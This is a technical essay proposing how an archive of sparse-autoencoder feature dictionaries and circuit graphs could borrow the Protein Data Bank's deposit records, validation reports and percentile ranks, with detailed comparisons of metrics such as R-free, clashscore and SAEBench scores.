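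The most common problems in 2006 were mismatched sequences and wrongly described small molecules. Authors also accidentally uploaded the same coordinates for several entries. Curators checked that each entry matched its author's description, but did not judge the structure's quality. They reported the problems they found, but only the author could change the structure.

A feature dictionary can have similar faults. Someone may put the weights for layer 12 in the folder for layer 13, or shift a file of labels by one line so that every feature gets its neighbour's label. A program could catch many of these errors by running the dictionary on a little text and comparing the output with the deposited examples. SBGrid's test suggests this would be well worth doing. People would still have to read the description of a release, but they could not read all the labels, since Neuronpedia already had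 more than 50 million explanations in March 2025. An archive could have a language model compare labels with their evidence and send a sample of the doubtful cases to a curator.

### A minimum record for a feature dictionary

Each entry should contain more than a file of weights and the name of a model. It should include enough information for a stranger to load the dictionary, run the same text and get the same feature strengths. It should also state what the dictionary was trained on and where its labels came from.

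A model's name on Hugging Face can refer to different files over time, so the record needs the identifier of the exact revision. It also needs the options used to load the model. TransformerLens, a popular library for this research, can subtract an average from some of the weights as it loads them. This leaves the predictions of many models essentially unchanged but alters the activations. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide for SAELens, the main library for training SAEs, says it is often best to switch this off. A user who leaves it on may be giving the SAE activations unlike those it was trained on.

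The location in the model is another common source of confusion. According to the same guide, the location that TransformerLens calls `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` is `transformer.h.1` in Hugging Face's version of GPT-2. Some tools also count the input to the first layer as item zero, which makes it easy to be off by one. Activations from neighbouring layers have the same width, so using the wrong one gives somewhat worse results but no error message. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* explains how its layer numbers correspond to the model's outputs.

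Many people multiply the activations by a constant before training to bring them to a standard average size. Anyone using the dictionary must apply the same constant, unless its makers have already folded it into the weights. The released dictionary can also differ in form from the one that was trained. For example, SAELens can train a "BatchTopK" SAE, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, but it saves the result as a JumpReLU SAE with thresholds. The record should state both the trained form and the released form.

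Each entry must also give the revision of the training text, the length of the passages, and the seed that determined their order. A dataset record by chanind, in *openwebtext-llama3 / sae_lens.json*, has `"shuffled": true` and `"seed": null`, so it shows that the text was shuffled but not how. This does no harm while the shuffled copy remains on Hugging Face, but nobody could rebuild that copy from the original text.

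Each entry has to state the version of the training code, because defaults change. SAELens version 6 raised the default bandwidth for JumpReLU training from 0.001 to 0.05, so two researchers who both report "default settings" could have used bandwidths that differ by a factor of 50.

Each label needs its own record. Neuronpedia shows three labels for feature 4,480 in a dictionary for layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o mini wrote "instances of structured data often used in programming or database schemas", while two Gemini models produced the narrower "Json file metadata" and "JSON-like data structures". Neuronpedia names the model and method used for each label, which is good practice. However, someone could edit a method's prompt without changing the method's name, so the archive should also keep the full text of the prompt.

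When Lin and colleagues labelled parts of a model trained only on Python, the standard prompts gave labels such as "snippets of code", which fit nearly everything in that model. A prompt written for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". Lin and colleagues also had to simplify the sample code, because it contained words the model had never seen. Each entry should therefore include the evaluation text as well as the prompt, so that readers can check the label. They can't do this for one feature on Neuronpedia, which has two labels about JSON files but shows only the notice "No Known Activations" below them.

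| Item | Minimum to deposit | What the tools record today |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Encoder, decoder, offsets and thresholds; type of SAE in training and as released | SAELens saves the weights and the released type |
| Model | Exact revision, loading options, numerical precision | SAELens: model name, loading options and precision, but it does not ask for a revision |
| Place in the model | Exact location and the library whose naming applies | SAELens: location and type of model loader |
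| Activation scaling | Method, constant, and whether the weights already include it | SAELens: method |
| Training text | Dataset revision, passage length, number of tokens, seed | SAELens: dataset name, passage length, number of tokens and seed |
| Training code | Version and all settings, including defaults | SAELens: version and settings |
| Evaluation text | The passages, or a public dataset and the rule for selecting from it | Neuronpedia: information about the passages on feature pages |
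| Labels | Text, full prompt, model and date | Neuronpedia: text, method name and model |

SAELens already saves most of this information in a file called `cfg.json`, so the gaps would be easy to close. A typical example, BayesianMonster's *sae_lens_final / cfg.json*, lists the model, exactly where in it the activations came from, the dataset and the passage length. The uploader didn't have to type any of these into a form. Uploads made with other tools can include much less. A page headed *SAE* lists GPT-2, layer 6 and a dataset, but not where in layer 6 the activations came from or how long the passages were. Hugging Face shows a warning that the metadata are missing but still hosts the files.

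### A minimum record for a circuit graph

A circuit graph describes one prompt, so its record can be short. But the record has to include both the steps for reproducing the graph and an account of how the researcher chose it.

To repeat the calculation, other people need the exact prompt, split into tokens, because an extra space or a missing start marker can change the result. They also need the target, which is the output the graph explains. By default, the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues traces back from the most likely next tokens, using as many as it takes for their probabilities to add up to 95%, up to a maximum of ten, but users can choose other targets, including a direction in the model's activations.

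The graph's record should then link to the dictionary's own entry by identifier, because the library offers three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B alone, one per-layer and two cross-layer. Kleywegt and colleagues made a similar recommendation for electron microscopy, where several structures from one experiment can end up in separate entries linked only by a published paper.

Pruning settings affect what a reader sees. Circuit-tracer keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes by default, then prunes the graph to the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence on the output and the smallest set of edges that accounts for 98%. Lowering the node threshold to 60% would produce a simpler graph from the same calculation. It is safest to deposit the unpruned graph too. For a ten-token prompt on a 26-layer model, that graph would have about 7,500 features, 260 error nodes and 20 nodes for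 the input and output tokens. A table of every possible connection between these 7,780 nodes, at four bytes each, takes about 240 megabytes. That is tolerable for a graph that supports a published claim, but not for every experiment on a website.

Error nodes must stay in the deposit. If the researcher removes them, the rest of the graph looks more complete than it is.

Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* shows how much of this uploaders have to supply today. The site requires four pieces of metadata: a short name, a model identifier, the prompt, and the prompt's tokens. The transcoders, software version and pruning settings are optional. The model identifier in the example is "gemma-2-2b", which would be the same for all three sets of transcoders. The format has a node type for reconstruction error, but a file without these nodes would still pass validation.

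| Item | Minimum to deposit | Neuronpedia's upload format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text and tokens | Required |
| Target | Output tokens or direction, with probabilities | Output nodes in the graph, but no separate field |
| Dictionary | Identifier and version of its entry | Optional links |
| Model | Exact revision and precision | Model name required, no field for revision |
| Pruning | All thresholds, and the unpruned graph | Thresholds optional |
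| Error nodes | All of them | Allowed, not required |
| Interventions | Every test, its strength and its result | No field |
| Choice of prompt | Rule for choosing it and number of prompts tried | No field |

The software that makes the graph can fill in most rows of this table, because it already uses those settings. The researcher has to fill in the last two, which matter most to a reader deciding how far to trust the graph.

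Lindsey and colleagues describe such graphs as hypotheses about circuits, which researchers can test with interventions. A list of successful interventions is poor evidence if the researcher tried many and reported only the ones that worked. In the Dallas example, it would help to know whether gentler settings than the published ones had also changed the answer. Neuronpedia's graph interface has supported interventions since August 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). It could log them and attach the log when a user deposits the graph. People could still run tests elsewhere and leave out the failures, but honest researchers would no longer have to remember to write down their failed tests.

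An archive could borrow the Protein Data Bank's use of a controlled vocabulary to record how the prompt was chosen. The depositor would pick one of three terms: "drawn at random from a named dataset", "fixed before any graph was made" or "chosen after seeing graphs". The depositor would also enter the number of prompts the researcher tried.

### Storing activations or computing them again

The remaining question is whether an archive should keep the activations themselves. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, which is how many numbers it passes from one layer to the next for each token. At two bytes per number, one billion tokens require

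10⁹ × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.6 terabytes

for a single layer, and about 120 terabytes for all 26. One billion tokens is not extravagant either. For one method of training JumpReLU SAEs, SAELens recommends two billion or more. This is also a small model, and the sum covers only one place per layer.

The ingredients needed to recompute the activations take up far less space than the 120 terabytes of activations. The billion tokens, at four bytes each, take up 4 gigabytes, the model's 2.6 billion parameters about 5 gigabytes, and an SAE with 16,384 features about 0.3. Recomputing the activations requires roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 5 × 10¹⁸ in all, which would take about half a day on one A100, a data-centre processor from 2020. That is too little computing time to justify storing the activations.

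If a model's weights are open, an entry can give a recipe for recomputing the activations instead of storing them. The recipe consists of the model revision, the text, the loading options, the place in the model where the activations are read, and the code. The archive should keep its own copy of the model and text where the licences allow, because owners sometimes withdraw models and texts. If it cannot keep the text, it can keep a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents, so that researchers who find another copy can check that it is identical. For a dictionary trained on proprietary text, the recipe would name a public text instead, which is enough to test the dictionary.

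The recomputed activations will rarely match the originals to the last digit. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the machine and batch size. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Processors usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes the discrepancies much smaller than in this example. Most features will barely change, but one close to its threshold may switch on in one run and off in another. In a TopK SAE, another feature may replace it among the k active features.

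It would be better to deposit a small sample of the actual activations than a hash of them, because a hash would change with the slightest difference in rounding. Activations for ten thousand tokens of Gemma-2-2B would need 46 megabytes per layer, or 1.2 gigabytes for all 26 layers. Depositors could run the sample on two different machines and report how far the results differ, which would give later users a reasonable tolerance. A user whose numbers fall well outside it has probably used the wrong revision, layer or scaling. The archive could run the same comparison on the day of deposit and return the entry if it fails.

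### When nobody outside can run the model

Instructions for reproducing a result don't help outsiders if the model's weights are private, as Claude's are. For closed models, an archive has to rely on a mix of stored data and trust in what other people report.

The most direct substitute is a larger sample of stored activations. One million tokens from one layer of a model with a width of 10,000 would fill 20 gigabytes. Outsiders could run the dictionary on the sample, measure how well it reconstructs the activations and see whether features respond where their labels say they should. The archive should choose the text after the company has deposited the dictionary. Otherwise, the company could select passages on which the dictionary does well. Even then, outsiders could not measure how the reconstruction affects the model's predictions, because that requires running the model's remaining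 layers. They would also have to trust that the activations came from that model. A company may also refuse to release a large sample in case it helps competitors imitate the model.

Hashes reveal almost nothing, so a company could accept them more easily. Before starting the analysis, it could deposit hashes of the model's weights, the dictionary and the list of prompts it planned to study. An auditor who later gained access could use the hashes to check whether the company had swapped the model or dropped prompts that gave awkward results. Short items such as labels need a secret random string added before hashing, because outsiders could otherwise guess them by hashing likely phrases until one matched. A hash only proves that a file hasn't changed, not that the dictionary is any good.

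The company could also run checks for the archive, which would send it prompts and interventions and get back the outputs. This would cost little. Where the company sells access to the same model, outsiders can partly verify the outputs, because those produced without interventions should resemble what customers get. They cannot verify the outputs produced with interventions, which are the ones that test a circuit graph.

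A third party could verify those. An auditor working on the company's computers would follow the recipe, compare the activations with the deposited sample, repeat the main interventions and publish the results without releasing the weights. This comes closest to the checks anyone can run on an open model. It is also the most expensive option and requires an auditor whom both the company and other researchers trust, so it probably makes sense only for graphs and dictionaries that support important claims. The auditor should do this when the entry is deposited, because companies retire models and may not keep them in working order.

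Stored samples and hashes seem a reasonable minimum for every closed-model entry. Each entry should also have a compulsory field for who has repeated the calculation, with four permitted values: the archive, a named third party, the depositor, or nobody.

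## How the PDB checks an entry and reports its quality

A complete, well-described entry can still contain a bad atomic model. Kleywegt and colleagues recount that in the late 1980s some crystallographers began to realise that their structures varied in reliability and that a few were completely wrong. Over the next two decades, crystallographers developed tests for such errors. Since 2013 the PDB has run a standard set of tests on each new crystal structure and published the results with the entry in a validation report.

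The tests come from a panel of crystallographers that the wwPDB convened in 2008. *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011) sets out the panel's recommendations. Similar panels met for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) and electron microscopy. All three panels recommended checking the model and the data separately, as well as the fit between them.

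### Checking the model, the data and the fit

Chemists know a lot about any protein before its structure is solved, so software can find many mistakes in a model without looking at the diffraction data. It flags any bond length or angle more than five standard deviations from the standard value. It also looks for atoms that overlap and for groups of atoms with the wrong handedness. For ligands, which are small molecules such as drugs that bind to the protein, a program called Mogul compares their geometry with that of similar fragments in a database of small-molecule crystals.

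One mistake often makes a model fail several of these tests. Read and colleagues describe a threonine, an amino acid, that someone had built into the map backwards. Two of its bond angles were off by five and seven standard deviations, its atoms collided with their neighbours, and its side chain had an unlikely twist.

Measurements can be faulty before anyone builds a model from them. For example, a crystal may be twinned, meaning that differently oriented regions have grown together so that their spots coincide. Twinning changes the spread of brightness among the spots, which software can detect from the measurements alone. Read and colleagues found signs of it in 2.5% of entries. Software also looks for single measurements that are implausibly strong. If more than one in a thousand measurements fail this test, something is usually fundamentally wrong with the data.

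The traditional measure of fit between model and data is the R-factor:

R = Σ ||F_obs| − |F_calc|| / Σ |F_obs|

Here |F_obs| is the measured amplitude of a spot, |F_calc| is the amplitude that the atomic model predicts, and the sums run over the spots. R is zero when the predicted amplitudes match the measured ones exactly. If three spots have measured amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40, and the model predicts 90, 70 and 40, then R is 20/200, or 0.10.

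R is a weak test because refinement programs are designed to reduce it, and they can do so by fitting errors in the measurements. In 1992 the crystallographer Axel Brünger introduced a remedy similar to the held-out test set in machine learning. Before refinement, crystallographers set aside 5–10% of the spots, which the program never uses. R-free is R calculated from only those spots. Fitting noise lowers R but not R-free, so a wide gap between the two suggests overfitting.

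R-free depends on the withheld spots being independent of the rest, and in some crystals they aren't. If the crystallographer has overlooked a symmetry, one of two spots that should be equal may be withheld while the other is used to fit the model. Read and colleagues warn that this makes R-free look better than it should.

A single number for the whole structure also can't show everything wrong with it. *Worldwide Protein Data Bank validation information* (Smart, Horský and colleagues, 2018) compares two entries for the same enzyme, 2de2 and 2de4. Both have a resolution of 1.8 Å and an R-free of 0.20, yet they differ considerably in backbone geometry, clashes and local fit.

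To find local problems, software compares two electron density maps, one that it calculates from the model alone and one that also uses the measurements. For each residue (one amino acid in the chain), it adds up the differences at points around the atoms:

RSR = Σ |ρ_obs − ρ_calc| / Σ |ρ_obs + ρ_calc|

This real-space R-value, or RSR, tends to be worse for amino acids that are usually on the protein's surface, where the density is poorer. It also gets worse as resolution does. The software therefore takes each residue's RSR, subtracts the average for the same amino acid at similar resolution, and divides by the standard deviation. The PDB counts a residue as an outlier if the result, called RSRZ, is above 2.

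Entry 1F83 shows how a local measure can reveal a poorly supported part of a structure. Its depositors described a peptide bound to an enzyme. Only 10% of the enzyme's residues were RSRZ outliers, compared with 96% and 100% in the two parts of the peptide. There was hardly any evidence that the peptide was there, and the depositors' claim was retracted.

The PDB also recalculates R and R-free from the deposited files and prints the results beside the depositor's figures. Good agreement suggests that the depositor uploaded the right data and that the PDB's software read them correctly. Read and colleagues report that recalculation could not reproduce the published R to within 0.05 for up to 10% of the entries with data.

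### The headline measures

The report opens with a summary of a few measures (five for a protein crystal structure). *On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB* (Brzezinski, Dauter and colleagues, 2020) reports these five for the 141,154 crystal structures that were in the archive in December 2019, which gives a sense of typical values.

| Measure | What it counts | Average, December 2019 |
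|---|---|---:|
| R-free | Mismatch between the model and the withheld measurements | 0.234 |
| Clashscore | Serious overlaps between atoms, per 1,000 atoms | 8.05 |
| Ramachandran outliers | Residues whose backbone has a very unusual shape | 0.49% |
| Side-chain outliers | Residues whose side chain has a very unusual shape | 3.26% |
| RSRZ outliers | Residues that fit the density poorly for their type and resolution (RSRZ above 2) | 4.05% |

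An overlap counts towards the clashscore if it is at least 0.4 Å. Most of the contacts involve hydrogen atoms, which make up about half of a protein but hardly show up in X-ray experiments. Crystallographers have traditionally left them out of their models, so the PDB's software uses the MolProbity program to add them before counting clashes. *Model validation* (Richardson, Williams and colleagues, 2018), which comes from the laboratory that develops MolProbity, likens the test to an oversized R-free. If the heavier atoms are in the right places, there should be room for hydrogens that the crystallographers did not take into account.

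The Ramachandran measure concerns the backbone, which can twist about two bonds in each residue. A Ramachandran plot shows one twist angle against the other. Many combinations would make atoms collide, so more than half of the plot is nearly empty. MolProbity draws a boundary that contains 99.95% of the residues in a set of high-quality structures, and any residue outside it is an outlier. Side chains have a limited number of preferred shapes, called rotamers, and MolProbity checks for side chains that don't resemble any of them.

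This list leaves out bond lengths and angles, although chemists understand them better than anything on it. Refinement programs hold them close to their standard values, so even a badly wrong model can have excellent bond lengths. A good result is more convincing on a measure that the program did not optimise directly, and Gore and colleagues explain that refinement does not typically optimise the headline measures directly.

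This argument weakens as refinement programs change. The widely used program *phenix.refine* has an option that pushes the backbone towards common Ramachandran angles. *Use of knowledge-based restraints in phenix.refine to improve macromolecular refinement* tested the option on 19 low-resolution structures, and the Ramachandran results improved significantly in every case. Using the option makes sense when a map is too blurred to show the backbone clearly, but afterwards a lack of Ramachandran outliers is mostly evidence that the crystallographer switched it on.

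Kleywegt and colleagues regard this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. They point to low-resolution entries that have good Ramachandran and rotamer scores but are not great models by other criteria. Clashscores can mislead too. *CERES*, which describes the re-refinement of electron microscopy models, suggests that some very low clashscores came from giving too much weight to the term that keeps atoms apart. The organisers of a 2019 modelling challenge left Ramachandran and rotamer results out of their scoring. According to *Cryo-EM model validation recommendations based on outcomes of the 2019 EMDataResource challenge*, programs often restrain both, and many models had no outliers.

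Satisfying several measures at once without improving the model is harder than satisfying one. Richardson and colleagues say any one measure can be gamed at the expense of the others, so validation should cover as many as is feasible. They also advise against nudging two atoms apart until their overlap is just under 0.4 Å, since the clash usually means a whole group of atoms is in the wrong place. An interpretability archive would have the same problem with reconstruction error, because training a feature dictionary directly minimises it.

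### From a private test to a public report

Crystallographers can test a structure long before they deposit it. The wwPDB runs an anonymous validation server, and refinement programs can send files to the same software automatically. Gore and colleagues counted about 600 such tests a week in 2017, when the PDB received a little over 200 deposits a week. That is almost three tests per deposit, though some people probably tested one structure many times and others never used the service.

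Depositors submit entries through OneDep, which the wwPDB introduced in 2014 to replace the separate systems of its regional centres. They upload the model, the data and the description, and OneDep checks for missing items and unlikely values. For example, one statistic should normally be between 0.01 and 0.2, so OneDep issues a warning if a depositor types 13 instead of 0.13 (Young, Westbrook and colleagues, 2018, *Worldwide Protein Data Bank biocuration supporting open access*).

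OneDep then produces a preliminary validation report. Before submitting the entry, the depositor has to download the report and either accept it or upload better files. The wwPDB strongly encourages depositors to correct any problems before accepting the report, but they can accept one full of outliers.

When an entry is submitted, it receives its identifier and goes to a biocurator. The wwPDB received 11,641 deposits in 2016, about 680 for each of the 17 biocurators it had when Young and colleagues were writing. The average number of entries a biocurator processed in a year had nearly doubled since 2008, partly because of OneDep. The software can check ligands reliably only after the biocurators have identified them, because the checks depend on which atoms have single bonds and which have double bonds. Once the biocurators have finished, the software runs all the tests again and produces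 the official report.

During one six-month period, biocurators flagged at least one common problem in about 13% of deposits. Wrong handedness accounted for 26% of the problems, faulty links in the chain for 24% and atomic clashes for 12%. Depositors replaced the model, the data or both in 29% of the deposits made in 2015 and 25% of those made in 2016. Some of these replacements followed comments from journal referees, who also see the official report.

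The wwPDB gives the report only to the depositor, who can send it to a journal with the manuscript. Every page has the watermark "For Manuscript Review", whereas preliminary reports have "Not For Manuscript Review", so an editor can easily spot the wrong one. The report contains the test results but not the coordinates or the measurements, so referees can judge a structure's quality without getting a copy of it. This helps with the fear of competitors that made authors deposit late. The wwPDB says the requirement has not affected the number of papers submitted to the IUCr's journals.

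The PDB releases the entry when the paper appears. If no paper has appeared after a year, the depositor must release or withdraw the entry. The report becomes public with the entry, without a watermark. A short version lists up to five outliers for each test, and a full version lists them all. Machine-readable files also give results for every residue, which model-building programs can use to mark the doubtful parts of a structure on screen.

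### Two percentile ranks

Few people outside crystallography know whether a clashscore of 8 is good, and according to Young and colleagues, more than 80% of the people who use PDB data have little or no expertise in structural biology. The report therefore turns each headline measure into a percentile rank, the percentage of entries whose result is equal or worse. It shows the rank as a marker on a bar from red (poor) to blue (good).

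Each bar has two markers. The black one shows how the entry compares with all crystal structures in the archive, and the white one shows how it compares with those of similar resolution, meaning the narrowest range that includes at least 1,000 entries. A careful model at 3.2 Å might score better than only 30% of all crystal structures but 85% of those near 3.2 Å. The 30% is more useful to a biologist who needs an accurate structure and can choose among several, while the 85% is more useful to a referee judging how well the authors used their data. For NMR and electron microscopy, the white marker compares an entry with all others from the same method.

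A rank can make small differences look large. An entry with no Ramachandran outliers gets 100, because every other entry is equal or worse. If many entries have none, a single outlier can put an otherwise identical model much lower in the ranking.

The European data centre's website orders entries for the same protein by quality, using harmonic means of their ranks together with their resolution. With ranks of 90, 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 63 but the harmonic mean is only about 25, so two good results can't make up for a very bad one. Smart and colleagues found that the best entry still depends on what the user wants. Among 47 entries containing the protein elongin-B, 5t35 was the best overall, but 4b9k had the best version of one part.

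Ranks go out of date as the archive grows, so the wwPDB recalculates them for every entry, in principle once a year. Because new structures are usually better than old ones, an old entry's rank falls even though its model has not changed. Brzezinski and colleagues give the example of 2RSP, an entry from 1990. On a combined score it was better than 69% of the structures deposited before it, but by 2019 it was better than only 36% of the archive. Read and colleagues had predicted this effect and thought people might find it disconcerting. Both comparisons are fair, because the crystallographers did good work by the standards of 1990 and someone choosing a structure now can often find a better one.

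Recalculation also lets the wwPDB use better tests, which can find mistakes in old entries that nobody could have detected when they were deposited. The latest round was in April 2026. According to the wwPDB's *Updated Validation Reports for Released PDB and EMDB Entries*, the new ranks are based on the archive as of 31 December 2025, and the testing software includes updates to MolProbity and to the program that measures local fit. The wwPDB kept the previous reports, so readers can still look up the older figures.

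The 2026 reports also include new rank information for the Q-score, which measures how clearly each atom shows up in an electron microscopy map. Microscopy entries had no rank for the fit between model and map until October 2025, when the wwPDB added one to the reports of newly released entries. *Introducing the first 3DEM Model-Map percentile slider to the wwPDB validation report* (Persikova, 2025) announced the addition. Before that, the summary for a microscopy structure covered only the model's geometry, which a refinement program can make look good even where the map is poor.

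One of the changes in 2026 corrected an error in the reports. The wwPDB's software and Mogul described aromatic rings differently, so Mogul found too few comparable fragments for adenine, a component of DNA and many other molecules, and the diagrams in the reports misrepresented its geometry. The software company Global Phasing noticed the problem and told the wwPDB.

### How quality has changed, and why

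Crystal structures have become much better on these measures. Gore and colleagues found that the distribution of Ramachandran outliers changed little from 1995 until about 2005 and then began to narrow. Only 25 (0.2%) of the crystal structures deposited in 2016 had more than 5% Ramachandran outliers. Side-chain outliers and clashscores followed similar trends. Richardson and colleagues report that the average clashscore of new structures at medium resolution fell from 11 in 2002 to about 4.

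NMR structures showed no perceptible change in any of the three geometry measures between 2006 and 2016. The quality of ligand bond lengths and angles in crystal structures also did not change for a decade.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement in crystal structures came from validation. The PDB's validation reports can't have started the improvement, because it was under way about eight years before the PDB issued the first one in 2013. Richardson and colleagues describe the fall in clashscores as remarkably steady, which also counts against a large effect from the reports alone. But crystallographers were using validation software well before then. PROCHECK, the first widely used program for checking protein models, came out in 1993, and MolProbity followed in 2002.

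Better software for building and refining models could also explain the improvement, but much of that software is better because its developers built validation into it. Phenix and Coot, two of the main programs, can both run MolProbity's tests, so a crystallographer can find and fix a clash before depositing the model. This makes the two causes difficult to separate, even in principle.

Some of the gain might be cosmetic, since programs can now restrain the backbone directly. The score that Brzezinski and colleagues used for proteins provides some reassurance:

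Q = (P_R-free + P_RSRZ + P_geometry) / 3

Each P is a percentile rank, and P_geometry combines clashes with backbone and side-chain outliers. Two thirds of the score comes from the fit to the data, which is harder to improve by restraining the geometry. The score stagnated for several years, then rose substantially over the decade to 2019. The models probably became more accurate, but the combined score doesn't show how much each part contributed to the rise.

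The requirement to deposit structure factors, introduced in 2008, is another likely cause. Gore and colleagues quote an observation from about 2002 that crystallographers were less likely to deposit their data when their models had a high R-free. This is better evidence of a tendency to withhold data for weaker structures than the handful of famous cases. Once crystallographers had to deposit the data, anyone could check how well a model fit it, and a poor model became more embarrassing.

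Peer review seems to have had less effect on quality than one might expect. Brzezinski and colleagues ranked each structure against earlier ones of similar resolution. Structures still without a paper ranked higher on average (61.4%) than those that had appeared in a journal (58.0%). More than a third of the structures without a paper came from structural genomics projects, which solved proteins in large numbers and generally did it well. Good laboratory routines can evidently produce good structures without peer review. However, Brzezinski and colleagues link the *FEBS Journal*'s high position in a 2007 ranking to its early request for validation reports. The request may have improved quality, but careful crystallographers may also have been more willing to send their papers to a journal that asked for the reports.

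Ligands provide the most useful comparison, because the same people refined them in the same crystals with the same computers. The reports flag bad ligand geometry just as they flag bad protein geometry, yet by 2016 ligand geometry had not improved, probably because it is harder for a crystallographer to fix. Experts have worked out standard bond lengths and angles for the amino acids, and refinement programs use them automatically. For a new ligand, the crystallographer has to obtain these values separately, and a poor method will give poor geometry. The wwPDB held a workshop on the problem in 2015 and began to implement its recommendations. The comparison with NMR is less informative, because reports for NMR entries only became available in 2016.

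In 2015 and 2016, depositors replaced their files in at least a quarter of cases. This is the clearest sign that formal checks change entries, though it does not show how much better the new files were. Validation probably improved crystal structures a lot, mainly by changing what crystallographers and their software looked for during refinement. The PDB's reports came late in that process and seem to have contributed less.

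### Why the PDB flags more than it refuses

An outlier can be correct. In entry 2HYV, a structure of the calcium-binding protein annexin, the fiftieth residue is a valine that helps hold a calcium ion in place. The valine's backbone has an unusual shape, so the software consistently flags it as a Ramachandran outlier. Gore and colleagues use it as an example of a genuine feature that may be of biological interest.

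Valid outliers like this are rare, but Richardson and colleagues argue that they very likely have a function that justifies the energy needed to hold a backbone in a strained shape. An archive that refused outliers, or pressed depositors to remove them, would lose some of the most interesting parts of its structures.

MolProbity draws its boundary so that about 0.05% of the residues in the high-quality reference set are outliers. The average entry in 2019 had 0.49%. If genuine outliers are as common in ordinary entries as in the reference set, only about one outlier in ten is genuine. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure will vary a good deal with resolution. But the PDB can't treat every outlier as a mistake or assume that most are harmless, so someone has to look at the electron density to decide which are genuine.

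The tests can also be wrong. The reports used to include a measure called LLDF, which compared how well a ligand fitted the density with how well its neighbours did. Among entries released before the end of 2016, it flagged 34% of the ligands it could assess. The wwPDB later dropped LLDF because it was sometimes misleading. If the PDB had refused entries with a bad LLDF, it would have turned away some sound structures.

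OneDep refuses some deposits, but for reasons that software can judge with confidence, such as missing structure factors. Where the judgment is less certain, Read and colleagues proposed two kinds of warning: a "concern" for a possible error that the depositor could correct, such as the wrong symmetry, and an "unusual feature" for something outside the depositor's control, such as a twinned crystal. Twinning could become a concern if it affected more than 20% of the crystal and the depositor had apparently ignored it during refinement. The panel also wanted depositors to be able to comment on the warnings, and in 2017 the wwPDB was working on this.

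The drawback of this policy is that doubtful results stay in the archive with a warning attached. For example, entry 1ZK4 contains an enzyme bound to a helper molecule called NADP. The RSR for the NADP is 0.67, and the wwPDB regards anything approaching 0.4 as a poor fit. The validation report shows this, but to someone who downloads only the coordinates, the NADP will look as reliable as the rest of the structure.

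Read and colleagues believed their tests would have flagged all the notorious bad structures of the preceding years, including some that were probably fabricated. They proposed giving referees a summary of the results so that someone would see the flags before publication.

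## Checking a shared feature dictionary

An archive of feature dictionaries could build its validation report from existing measures, since researchers already score dictionaries in many ways and Neuronpedia hosts a page of results. The archive would have to choose which scores to include and standardize how it computes them. It would also have to explain how much a good score proves, which is harder because several of the usual scores are nearly as high for dictionaries that can't have learned much about the model as for other dictionaries.

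### Measures for a quality report

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests into one suite and applies it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Testing a dictionary of 16,000 features takes just under two hours on a single consumer graphics card, plus about two and a half hours of preparation that can be reused for later dictionaries for the same model. An archive could therefore run the suite on most deposits.

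The table lists the measures an archive could report. The last column shows which scores to discount, just as one would discount a protein structure's scores on measures that refinement programs optimise.

| Measure | What it shows | Does training optimise it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features | How many features the dictionary uses per token | Yes: the designer fixes it or penalises it |
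| Unused features | Share of features that never activate on a large sample of text | Sometimes: some training programs add a term to keep every feature in use |
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's predictive ability survives the reconstruction | Nearly: training minimises the error in the activations, which usually helps the predictions too |
| Label accuracy | Whether a label predicts where the feature is active in unseen text | No |
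| Splitting and absorption | Whether a concept's main features miss cases that other features pick up | No, and the pressure for sparsity encourages absorption |
| Sparse probing | How well one feature, or a few, can identify a known concept | No |
| Steering | Whether changing a feature changes the output as expected | No |

The first two rows are descriptions of a dictionary more than measures of its quality. A dictionary with few active features is easier to read but reconstructs the activations less accurately. Karvonen and colleagues found that no single number of active features suits every purpose, though 50 to 150 is a reasonable compromise. The number of unused features depends on how much text the archive uses, since a feature for something rare may not activate in the first million tokens.

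In SAEBench's label test, a judge model gets a feature's label and 14 fresh passages, four that activate the feature and ten random ones, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so a judge that always answered "no" would score about 71%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses 50 activating passages and 50 others, so the same judge would score 50%. Both tests are called automated interpretability, but their scores are not comparable.

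A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still suffer from splitting or absorption. Splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Absorption happens when a general feature fails to activate on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a dictionary with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" would have to activate both on the word "pig". Because training favors activating fewer features, the dictionary may instead learn one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig". Similarly, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may activate on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%.

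Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption with spelling, because anyone can check the first letter of a word. They train an ordinary classifier to find the direction that stands for each letter in the model's activations, and then find the main features for that letter. Where the main features fall short on a word, they calculate

absorption = A / (A + M)

where M is what the main features contribute along that direction and A is what other features contribute. If the main feature for S contributes 1 and a feature for the word "snake" contributes 3, absorption for "snake" is 0.75.

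Sparse probing starts from a concept people have already labelled, such as the profession of the person in a short biography. The tester finds the feature whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, and uses that feature alone to classify new texts. SAEBench has 35 of these tasks from five datasets.

In a steering test, the researcher changes features while the model is running. One version, RAVEL, checks whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". In two related tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher deletes a set of features and checks whether a classifier loses one concept and keeps the others.

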